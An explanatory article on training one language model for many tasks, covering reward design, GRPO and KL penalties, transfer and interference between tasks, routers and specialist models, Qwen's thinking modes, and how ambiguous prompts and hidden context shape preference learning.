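# Training one language model to do many tasks through the same text interface

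## Tasks, prompts, rewards and the policy

Multi-task training of a language model means adjusting one set of parameters to handle many kinds of request. A language model is a neural network that takes in a text (the prompt) and produces another text (the response) one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The parameters are numbers, often billions of them, that determine how likely each possible next token is. Developers first set them in pretraining, by training the network to predict the next token across a large body of text. They then adjust them in post-training so that the model responds usefully to requests. The same parameters have to handle both requests with one right answer and requests with many good answers but no single right one.

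Machine-learning researchers have studied multi-task learning since the 1990s. They hoped that what a system learns for one task would help it with others, and they worried that different tasks would require conflicting changes to a shared system. The same hope and worry apply to language models, where the tasks all use text for input and output and differ mainly in how developers score the answers.

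### Three requests and their scores

Three users send requests to the same model. One asks which city is the capital of Australia, and another asks for a short poem about the first frost of the year. The third pastes in a newspaper article about a bridge closure and asks for a three-sentence summary. Training assigns each response a number, called the reward, and adjusts the model to increase it. The reward comes from a different source for each of these requests.

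A few lines of code can check whether a model has correctly named the capital of Australia. In *Omni-Thinker*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, coding, factual questions and creative writing. A factual answer earned 1 if its text matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, so "Canberra" would score 1 and "Sydney" 0. This is a verifiable reward, meaning that a fixed check computes it. They put the right answer into the prompt among 15 plausible wrong ones, because they found that fully open questions gave less steady improvement and left more room for guessing.

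No string of characters is the correct poem. Developers often turn here to a reward model, a separate model that learns from people's comparisons of responses and can then score any new response. *RLMR* (2025), a paper on creative writing, describes a reward model that learned from 200,000 samples, each with a prompt and two responses, of which a person had picked the better. It rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

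$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. A response that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Nathan Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A poem's score of 3 therefore can't be meaningfully compared with the score of 1 for correctly naming a capital.

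A summary has to be faithful to the article, which a reader can check, but many different summaries would pass. Developers can have a judge, a second language model with written criteria, score the summary. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) prints a prompt for judging summaries on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. A simple text search then extracts the score from the judge's reply. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a more general version, in which the judge assesses each criterion of a rubric and the results are combined into one number. Rubrics extend training well beyond mathematics and code, but the training then depends strongly on the quality of the judge.

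Developers choose how to score each kind of request. For creative writing, Li and colleagues used a judge, while *RLMR* used a reward model. Because the scoring can vary, Li and colleagues define a task as a set of prompts together with a reward function, which is the standard for judging answers. If one developer scores the bridge summary for coverage and another scores it for brevity, they are training two different tasks on the same prompts. A domain is a family of tasks that share a kind of reward, such as mathematics or general chat.

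Large developers already mix scorers within one stage of training. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a general stage that scores responses to some prompts with fixed rules, others with a judge given a reference answer, and others with a reward model when no reference answer exists. In *AgentOmnia* (2026), a router uses task metadata to send each response to rule checks, rubric scoring or both, and every result is converted to 0 or 1. This puts the rewards on a common scale but loses the difference between a decent summary and an excellent one.

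### One interface for every task

A model's interface is the form of its inputs and outputs. A language model's interface never changes, which is unusual in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes the general process, in which an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. In games and robotics, the states and actions can differ from task to task. For example, balancing a pole on a cart involves four measurements and a push to the left or right, neither of which would be useful in chess.

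Robotics researchers put effort into handling this mismatch. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026), which trains a single controller on many humanoid tasks, pads shorter sensor readings with zeros, masks the actions that a task lacks, and gives the network a learned vector that identifies the current task. Another common solution is a separate output module, or head, for each type of robot. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) argues that separate heads hide any structure the robots' movements share, while padding everything to one length can line up coordinates with different physical meanings. As a compromise, it shares the gripper's open-and-close command and keeps the arm joints separate where the robots' arms differ.

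Language systems also used to have a separate output layer, or head, for each task. *Improving Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks via Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Understanding* (2019) shares the lower layers of a network across tasks but gives each task its own head, so a classifier and a text generator are separate parts of the network. In *BAM! Born-Again Multi-Task Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2019), the task-specific classifiers hold less than 0.01% of the parameters. Even so, the heads determined which task the system did, because an engineer had to choose one before the system could produce an answer. Once researchers had recast such tasks as instructions with text answers, there was no head to choose, and the prompt alone had to specify the task.

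In the usual setup for a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the whole response. The policy is the model, which gives each possible response a probability $\pi_\theta(o \mid q)$, where $q$ is the prompt, $o$ the response and $\theta$ the model's parameters. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. An episode has more steps when the conversation has several turns or the model uses outside tools.

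### Imitation, then reward

Post-training typically starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good responses. Someone supplies a good response to a prompt, the model computes the probability of each token in it, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable. The procedure is the same whether the prompt asks for a country's capital, a poem or a summary.

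Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, established the standard sequence with OpenAI's InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Then they collected rankings of the model's outputs on 33,000 prompts, trained a reward model to predict those rankings, and used it to train the policy on 31,000 more prompts. The prompts already covered a mixture of tasks. Among those for the reward model, 45.6% asked the model to generate some text, 12.4% were open questions and 4.2% asked for summaries.

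The last step is reinforcement learning (RL), and in it the model learns from its own attempts. It samples responses to a prompt, a scorer gives each a reward, and the optimiser makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. The mathematics behind this is the policy gradient. For one prompt, the expected reward is the sum over all possible responses of probability times reward:

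$$J(\theta) = \sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\, R(q,o)$$

The gradient of $J$ is the direction and size of the parameter change that would raise it fastest. Nobody can sum over every possible text, but the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$ turns the gradient into an average over responses that the model has actually sampled:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(q,o)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\big]$$

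The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)$ points in the direction that makes response $o$ more likely, and the reward scales the update in that direction. Gradient estimates from a few samples are noisy, so practitioners subtract a comparison level from the reward. This reduces the noise without changing the average gradient, as long as the comparison level does not depend on the response being scored. The difference is called the advantage, and it measures how much better or worse a response scored than the comparison level for its prompt.

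*DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes the SFT gradient in the same form as the RL gradient. For SFT, the multiplier on $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is always 1, and the responses come from a fixed dataset instead of the model. SFT can therefore only raise the probability of the example responses, whereas RL can also lower the probability of incorrect responses that the model generated.

### GRPO and the advantage

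*DeepSeekMath* also introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a common choice for training on verifiable rewards. Earlier practice estimated the comparison level with a second network about as large as the policy. GRPO drops that network, samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and compares each one with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

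If the model answers the question about Australia four times and gets it right once, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| Sydney | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Melbourne | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Sydney | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The update raises the probability of "Canberra" and lowers that of the other three. If a correct answer were worth 10 points instead of 1, the advantages would be the same, because the differences from the mean and the standard deviation would both grow tenfold. GRPO therefore removes some of the difference in scale between string-match rewards and reward model scores.

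When all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) stresses this problem for groups whose answers are mostly wrong but score alike. When only a few answers in a group are right, dividing by the standard deviation gives them large advantages. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question; a single correct answer among 64 would receive an advantage of about 7.9, compared with 1 for a correct answer in an evenly split group. Lambert's textbook describes this as a bias that may be useful, since the model may need to learn from rare successes on hard questions.

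GRPO has two further brakes. If the optimiser takes several steps on the same batch of responses, a clipping rule cancels the incentive to move a response's probability much further once it has already shifted by a set fraction in the desired direction. The other brake is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(o\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o\mid q)}\right]$$

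The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, usually from before RL began. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained model moves away from the reference. Training multiplies the divergence by a coefficient $\beta$, which *DeepSeekMath* set to 0.04, and subtracts the result from the reward objective. This penalty matters most when the reward is an imperfect measure of quality, as with the poem, because a model that moves far enough from the reference may produce texts that score well but read badly. There is less reason to use the penalty with verifiable rewards, and according to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models have removed it.

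### The joint objective

For $K$ tasks at once, the quantity to maximise is a weighted sum:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \; \mathbb{E}_{q \sim D_k,\; o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\big[R_k(q,o)\big]$$

$D_k$ is the collection of prompts for task $k$, and $R_k$ is the reward function that scores the responses. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts from $D_k$ and the responses the model samples for them. The weight $w_k$ sets how much the task counts. All tasks share the same parameters $\theta$, which is the source of the difficulties of multi-task training. If developers use a KL penalty, they subtract it from each task's term, and Li and colleagues allow a separate coefficient $\beta_k$ for each task.

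Developers often don't choose the weights deliberately. In one of their setups, Li and colleagues drew prompts at random from a pool of 12,000 mathematics problems and 5,500 factual questions, so mathematics had more than twice the weight. GRPO also changes the weights, because dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards reweights each prompt according to how evenly its sampled answers split between right and wrong. The updates therefore only approximately follow the objective stated in the formula.

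The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. If task $k$ has gradient $g_k$ and weight $w_k$, the parameters move along $w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 + \dots + w_K g_K$. The tasks share these parameters, so the poem's contribution to the update also affects how the model names the capital and writes the summary, and may improve or worsen its performance on both.

### Transfer and interference

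Training a model on one task can improve its performance on another, which is called transfer, or worsen it, which is called interference. Researchers measure both by testing the model on one task before and after training it on another. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found both effects. RL on mathematics alone raised accuracy on science questions from 34.9% to 42.5%, which is transfer. SFT on mathematics alone raised accuracy on mathematics from 82.0% to 84.4% but cut accuracy on logic puzzles from 31% to 15%. That drop is interference, and it is far larger than the margins of error of two or three points. Because the model was small, these figures are more useful as examples of the two terms than as predictions of how a large model would behave.

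Results are harder to compare when tasks share a run. In the same study, RL on a mixture of four domains raised the science score to 43.2%, well above the starting point but 5.3 points below the 48.5% reached by RL on science alone. That gap counts as interference only if the other tasks caused it, and the mixed run may have given the model less practice on science.

### Where trouble can enter

The prompt is one place where the task can be ambiguous. "Tell me about the first frost" could be a request for facts or for something more lyrical, and the model has no separate output head for each task that would determine which is meant.

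The reward can also be a source of error, since a scorer may be wrong about what people want. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. Both texts in each pair were grammatical, factually accurate and similar in length, so the reward models could not rely on those cues. Standard reward models did little better than chance at picking the text that people preferred. A model trained on such scores for its poems may be learning from noise, and the resulting updates change the same parameters it uses to answer factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is.

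Tasks can also interfere with each other through the size and direction of their updates. A task with very large gradients can dominate the summed gradient, and two tasks' gradients can point in opposing directions (gradient conflict), so that a step that improves the poem makes the summary worse. Generalisation is harder to predict because it appears on prompts that were never in training. For example, a model rewarded for vivid imagery in poems could start adding it to summaries too.

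## Why one model serves every task

The large developers build their products around general models, although training a separate model for each task would mostly eliminate interference, since updating a model that writes poems would not change the parameters of one that summarises articles. Five reasons support their choice. Users type requests into one text box without saying which task they mean. A single request may combine tasks. People ask for things that nobody trained the model to do. Training on one task can help with another. Serving many models costs more than serving one. Combined requests and new tasks make at least one general model necessary, and the other three reasons make it convenient. None of the five shows that a general model has to work alone.

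### How tasks came to share one format

Rich Caruana's 1997 paper *Multitask Learning* set out the hope that learning one task would help a network learn another. His networks shared a hidden layer among several tasks and gave each task its own output. In one experiment, the main task was to predict a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, using only what doctors knew before the patient was admitted to hospital. Caruana also trained the network to predict laboratory results that would arrive only later. Those predictions weren't needed for their own sake, but learning to make them improved the estimate of risk.

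In *The Natural Language Decathlon*, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) removed the separate outputs for each task by turning ten tasks into questions about a passage. For translation, the passage was an English text and the question asked for a German translation. For sentiment analysis, the passage was a film review and the question asked whether it was positive or negative. They trained ten copies of their network, each on one task, and compared them with a single network of the same size trained on all ten. Each task has its own measure, scored from 0 to 100.

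| Task | Ten separate models | One joint model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 75.5 | 74.3 | −1.2 |
| English–German translation | 25.5 | 13.7 | −11.8 |
| Summarisation | 24.0 | 24.6 | +0.6 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 72.8 | 69.2 | −3.6 |
| Sentiment analysis | 88.1 | 86.4 | −1.7 |
| Who did what to whom | 75.2 | 77.6 | +2.4 |
| Relation extraction | 15.6 | 34.7 | +19.1 |
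| Tracking a dialogue | 84.4 | 84.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing database queries | 72.6 | 58.7 | −13.9 |
| Resolving pronouns | 52.4 | 48.4 | −4.0 |

The joint model did worse than the separate models on seven of the ten tasks, and much worse on translation and database queries. The separate models had ten times as many parameters between them, which makes the small losses less surprising. But joint training more than doubled the score on relation extraction, which means finding facts such as who illustrated a book. The test used kinds of relation absent from the training data, so the result suggested that practice on varied tasks could help a model with unfamiliar ones.

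T5, which Google researchers introduced in 2019, treated every task as turning one text into another. A short prefix such as "summarize:" named the task, and the model wrote every answer as text, even a numerical rating of how similar two sentences were, such as "3.8". The same network and training objective could therefore serve every task. However, one model trained on the whole mixture of tasks generally did worse than separate copies fine-tuned for each task. Fine-tuning on each task after training on the mixture closed most of the gap. T5's best benchmark scores came from models with the same format and starting point but different final parameters.

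In 2021 two projects tested whether a model could follow instructions for tasks it had not been trained on. Google fine-tuned FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model, on more than 60 datasets rewritten as instructions. To test it on one type of task, the researchers left every dataset of that type out of training. FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given worked examples. The same training made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, perhaps because the training tasks used up their capacity. T0, an 11-billion-parameter model from the BigScience research collaboration, was trained on several wordings of each task and matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 unfamiliar datasets. This result suggested that how large a model must be to benefit from such training depends on the model and the prompts.

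For InstructGPT, OpenAI then used requests from customers instead of academic datasets. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They also preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on the FLAN and T0 data, which had little of the open-ended writing that customers wanted. Reinforcement learning lowered scores on some older benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, but Ouyang and colleagues reduced these drops by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into that stage.

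### Requests without labels

A single model can work out the task from the prompt as part of answering. McCann and colleagues found that their joint network produced German words only when translating and answered sentiment questions only with "positive" or "negative". However, their questions stated the task plainly, while users' prompts can be ambiguous.

The alternative is a router, a component that reads each request and forwards it to a specialist. A router's mistakes cost something, so the specialists have to be good enough to make up for them. Let $s$ be the average score when the router picks the right specialist, $f$ the score when it picks a wrong one, and $m$ the score of a single general model. If the router is right with probability $p$, the routed system wins when

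$$p\,s + (1-p)\,f > m, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

In the Decathlon results, the separate models average 58.6 and the joint model 57.2. A sentiment classifier that receives a translation request will score close to zero. If we count every misrouted request as zero, a router choosing among the separate models has to be right about 97.5% of the time to match the joint model. That looks achievable with ten tasks and formulaic questions, but it would be much harder with open-ended requests from the public, unless the separate models had a larger lead over the joint model than they did here.

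OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. The router failed for part of the first day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. Good specialist models are of little use when a request goes to the wrong one. But a router can work, and users need not know how many models are behind it. Handling requests that don't come labelled by task therefore requires a single entry point, but not a single set of parameters.

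### Mixed requests and new tasks

Suppose the user with the bridge article asks for a summary and then a poem based on it. Specialist models are easy to chain here because the summary model's text output can be the poetry model's input. Something still has to split the request, and the poetry model will not receive any detail that the summary left out. In *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, a researcher from Alibaba's Qwen team expects systems to develop in this way, with an orchestrator that plans the work and passes it to specialised agents. The orchestrator would have to understand every kind of request, so it would be a general model.

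Some mixed requests can't be split into separate tasks. If a user wants a rhyming summary that stays faithful to an article, every line has to meet both standards, so one model needs both skills. A model trained only to summarise won't rhyme, and one trained only on verse may invent a detail to complete a couplet. Developers could train a specialist for this combination, but they can't predict which combinations users will want, and there are too many to train a specialist for each. Qwen3's general training stage covered more than 20 kinds of task, and 20 tasks make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

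New tasks support the same conclusion more directly. No specialist exists for a task that nobody anticipated, so a router would need a general model to fall back on. FLAN and T0 showed that such a model can do useful work on unfamiliar kinds of task, and the Decathlon network gives some idea of how results change as tasks get further from the training data. It had learned to classify sentiment from film reviews, and with no further training it classified 82.1% of Amazon reviews and 80.8% of Yelp reviews correctly. Replacing the labels "positive" and "negative" with "happy" and "angry" lowered its accuracy only slightly.

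The network did less well on a second dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Guessing would score about 33%, and the network scored 62% without training on that dataset and 87% after fine-tuning. A general model's first attempt at a new task may therefore be usable but still well below what a model trained for that task could reach. If enough people request the task, a developer has reason to train either the general model or a separate one on it.

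### Help from other tasks

*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) tests transfer across very different tasks with more than 360 game tasks that a language model can play through text. The model sees a grid of characters with a legend and replies with a named action, such as a move to the right. Mazes, arcade games and survival games can all use this interface. However, the way the text presents a game matters a great deal. In Craftax, a survival game, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol earned 11.4% of the maximum reward with the grid and 0.3% with the game's original text display, which lists objects by their coordinates. Those averages come from only five episodes each.

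The training experiment used Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to train a single policy on 100 of the games. Training ran for 100 updates, each using 1,024 episodes in groups of 32. Advantages were computed as in GRPO, but without dividing by the standard deviation. Every game's total reward lay between −1 and 1, which kept games with large point totals from outweighing the others. On new instances of the same games, the average return rose from 0.012 to 0.319.

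They then gave the model 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically checked puzzles in areas such as algebra, geometry and graphs. For comparison, they used the same training method on 100 mathematics problems and, separately, on 100 coding problems.

| Training | Accuracy on Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 56.04% |
| Coding problems | 58.98% |
| Mathematics problems | 62.29% |
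| Games | 63.48% |

Training on games raised the model's accuracy on non-game problems by more than seven points, which is good evidence of transfer. Its 1.19-point lead over mathematics training is less certain, because the 95% interval (0.38 to 2.02) accounts for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs. Each game also generates new instances, so the game-trained model may have seen more variety than the model trained on 100 mathematics problems. Mathematics training did better on geometry and cognition puzzles. Changes on MathArena (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench (real software repairs) were inconclusive.

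Creus Castanyer and colleagues showed that training on a mixture of games can teach a policy something general. They did not compare the joint policy with 100 specialists trained under the same settings, so their result doesn't show how much the games interfered with one another.

Transfer makes a single model attractive when tasks help each other. It is a good reason to train them together at some stage, but it does not require a single model at the end. T5's researchers trained on a mixture of tasks and then fine-tuned separate copies, each of which kept much of the benefit of the mixed training. Specialists can also get general knowledge of language from the same pretrained model. Transfer can be negative too, as the Decathlon's translation score showed, which is a reason to separate tasks that don't help each other.

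### The cost of separate models

A 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, so ten models that each specialize in one task need about 140 gigabytes. Servers also run most efficiently when they process many requests at once with the same parameters. Ten models divide the traffic, and a model for an unpopular task may sit idle while another has a queue. Each model also needs its own testing and updates.

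Small task-specific add-ons avoid most of the extra memory. A common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021. Developers freeze the general model and train a small correction to some of its weight matrices, which are the tables of parameters inside each layer. For a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the corrected version is

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. If $d$ is 4,096 and $r$ is 8, then $W$ contains about 16.8 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ together contain 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. A server can keep one copy of $W$ in memory and switch between an add-on for poems and another for summaries.

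Training the poetry add-on can't damage or improve the summaries, because the shared parameters stay frozen and the summary add-on is untouched. The system still needs a way to choose an add-on for each request, and the rhyming summary needs two at once. Add-ons therefore considerably weaken the argument from cost, but not the arguments from mixed requests and new tasks.

Developers can also build some of the specialisation into the network. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Qwen used this design for Qwen3.8, released in August 2026. The largest open version has 2.4 trillion parameters and 512 experts per layer. In each layer, a token passes through ten experts that the router selects and one that all tokens share. Only about 95 billion parameters, or 4% of the total, are active for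 any one token.

The division of labour among experts develops during training, one token at a time. Nobody assigns one expert to poetry and another to arithmetic, and the division need not follow the boundaries people see between tasks. Different tokens use different experts, which may reduce interference, but every token also goes through shared parts of the network, where the tasks still affect one another. The design saves computation but not memory, since the server has to hold all 2.4 trillion parameters.

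A specialist model can also be cheaper. A company that labels millions of support messages a day does not need a model that can write poems, and a small model trained for labelling may do the job at a fraction of the price. Qwen combined two kinds of behaviour in one model and later separated them, partly because of this kind of demand.

### Qwen's thinking modes

Many recent models can either write out a long chain of reasoning before answering (thinking mode) or answer directly (non-thinking mode). Thinking helps with hard mathematics, but it is slow and uses more compute than needed for a simple question, such as one about a capital city. Qwen3, released in April 2025, offered both modes in one model. The team first trained the model to reason, then used SFT on examples of both behaviours. Users could select a mode by adding /think or /no_think to the prompt.

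The team used one model partly to avoid the cost and complexity of deploying two. Combining the two also let developers cut off the reasoning at a chosen length and get an answer based on the incomplete reasoning, although the team had not trained the model to do this.

Three months later, the Qwen team announced that it would stop using the hybrid mode and train thinking and non-thinking models separately to get the best quality, according to a statement quoted by the cloud company Nebius (2025). The team presented the resulting models, Qwen3-2507, as a response to user feedback and further research. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called the split a reversal. In one informal test, he found that the new thinking model drew a worse pelican on a bicycle than its non-thinking counterpart, so users choosing between the two can't always assume that the one that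 reasons longer is better.

*From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking* gives an insider's account of the difficulty. The software for switching modes was manageable, but the training data was hard to get right. Developers reward a direct model for brevity, correct formatting and speed on routine work such as rewriting and labelling, and a thinking model for spending more tokens on a difficult problem and exploring several routes to an answer. When the team did not curate the combined data carefully enough, the reasoning became bloated and the direct answers less crisp and more expensive. Many business customers wanted only the cheap direct answers, so they gained little from the merger. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, similarly judged that the savings from serving a hybrid did not justify the difficulty of training it.

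The Qwen team was also revising its post-training data at the time, so the July models' better scores don't show how much separating the modes contributed. Other developers kept both modes in one model, as in GLM-4.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which let users choose between an ordinary response and extended thinking.

Qwen has since returned to combined models. In February 2026, it released Qwen3.5 with both modes and published scores for each. The 2-billion-parameter version followed checkable instructions, such as length limits, 78.6% of the time when thinking and 61.2% when answering directly. The comparable small Qwen3 model had scored 72.5% and 68.2%. The score rose with thinking and fell without it, as one would expect if the two behaviours compete. But direct answers to a set of knowledge questions improved from 40.2% to 55.3% between the same two models. The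 models also differed in size, design and training data, so these scores don't show whether combining the modes did any harm.

At the start of 2025, many in the Qwen team hoped for a model that would infer from the prompt how much reasoning a request needed. In Qwen3.8 and Qwen4-35B-A3B, developers can set the reasoning effort through a setting they send alongside the prompt. The largest open version of Qwen3.8 has three effort levels and always reasons before answering, although the version that Qwen hosts can also answer directly. Qwen4-35B-A3B has four levels, and developers can also switch reasoning off, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). The same weights can therefore handle requests with different amounts of reasoning, but they rely partly on a label outside the text.

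## When the prompt does not settle which task is meant

A label such as Qwen's effort setting helps less when the task is already clear from the prompt. If each prompt belonged to exactly one task and the model could treat every prompt separately, one policy could match the best specialist on every task. Tasks interfere with each other because real prompts can fit more than one task and real models don't treat every prompt separately.

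### When every prompt identifies its task

*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) writes the training objective for one reward as an average over prompts. The joint objective for $K$ tasks can take the same form. Let $D_k(q)$ be the probability of drawing prompt $q$ from task $k$'s collection. Then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_q \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k D_k(q) \sum_o \pi(o \mid q)\, R_k(q,o).$$

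Assume first that each prompt occurs in only one task, $k(q)$. For any given prompt, all but one of the $K$ terms are then zero, which leaves

$$J(\pi) = \sum_q c_q \Big[\sum_o \pi(o \mid q)\, R_{k(q)}(q,o)\Big], \qquad c_q = w_{k(q)}\, D_{k(q)}(q).$$

We also assume that the policy can be any function of the prompt, so changing its responses to one prompt doesn't affect its responses to others. Each bracket then depends on a different part of the policy, and we can maximise the brackets one at a time. A bracket is an average of rewards, so it is largest when the policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring response. Because the factor $c_q$ is positive, it can't change which response that is. The same policy is therefore best for every task at once, whatever positive weights the developer chooses, even if poems count a hundred times as much as capital cities.

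A KL penalty does not disturb this result, because the penalty also splits by prompt. Each bracket becomes the expected reward minus $\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for that prompt. *EXACT* (2026) gives a proof that this quantity has exactly one maximiser:

$$\pi^*(o \mid q) = \frac{1}{Z(q)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o \mid q)\, e^{R(q,o)/\beta},$$

where $Z(q)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the definition of the divergence and rearranging gives a short way to check it:

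$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi}[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(q) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise. Since $c_q$ multiplies the whole bracket, the task weights drop out again.

Suppose the reference model names Canberra 25% of the time, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. With $\beta = 0.5$ the best policy names Canberra 71% of the time, and with *DeepSeekMath*'s value of 0.04 it almost always does. The way poems are scored does not affect these results. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula is the same for human preferences and for verifiable rewards, so it covers a mixture of the two.

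The penalty does change the best policy. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that maximising reward alone collapses the model's output. Asked for a poem about frost, for example, the model would write the same top-scoring one every time. With the penalty, the target is a distribution over responses, which they interpret as the result of a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

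The weights do matter if a developer multiplies each task's reward by its weight but applies the same unweighted penalty to every task. A heavier weight then acts like a smaller $\beta$, letting the policy move further from the reference on that task without affecting the others.

### A prompt that fits two tasks

Suppose that a user types only "The fall of Rome". In the training data, this prompt is a factual question with probability 0.6 and a request for a poem with probability 0.4. The policy receives the same text in both cases, so it has to use the same distribution over responses. What it maximises is the average reward

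$$\bar R(q,o) = \sum_k P(k \mid q)\, R_k(q,o), \qquad P(k \mid q) = \frac{w_k D_k(q)}{\sum_j w_j D_j(q)}.$$

With some invented rewards for three possible responses, the averages are as follows.

| Response | Reward as an answer (0.6) | Reward as a poem (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose answer | 1 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Poem | 0.2 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Explanation in verse | 0.7 | 0.7 | **0.70** |

The explanation in verse has the highest average score, even though it isn't the best response for either task. Choosing at random, with prose 60% of the time and a poem 40% of the time, would average only 0.59. If a label identified the task the user meant, the policy could score 1 in both cases, so the missing label lowers the best possible average by 0.30. More training or capacity can't recover that loss while the prompt stays the same.

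The task weights now matter because they enter $P(k \mid q)$. The verse explanation is best as long as the probability that the prompt is meant as a question lies between 0.375 and about 0.67. If the developer doubles the weight on factual questions, that probability rises to 0.75 and the prose answer becomes best, at 0.775. Adding a large poetry dataset also changes the default reading of every short, ambiguous prompt. These probabilities describe the training mixture, which may not match what users intend.

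The table assumes that each scorer knows which task it is judging. But the comparisons used to train a reward model may not record the task. Some raters may have judged the responses as explanations and others as poems. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for information that affects the comparisons but is not given to the reward model. They prove that a reward model trained in the usual way then ranks responses by their average chance of winning a comparison, a voting rule known as the Borda count. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average reward.

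For the prompt "The fall of Rome", the reward model's ranking differs from the ranking by average reward. If raters always pick the response that scores higher for the task they have in mind, the prose answer beats each of the others 60% of the time. The verse explanation beats the poem 60% of the time and the prose answer 40% of the time, an average of 50%, so the reward model ranks prose first. The comparisons show that raters who wanted a poem preferred verse, but not that prose was nearly worthless to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method using only comparisons can recover the ranking by average reward in every case.

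The researchers detected the problem with a modified reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response, which widens when raters seem to apply different standards. They tried it on data in which some raters had compared responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers pooled the two without labels. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) objects that a distribution of scores leaves the ambiguity unresolved, and proposes stating or inferring the context before scoring responses.

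### Labels in the prompt

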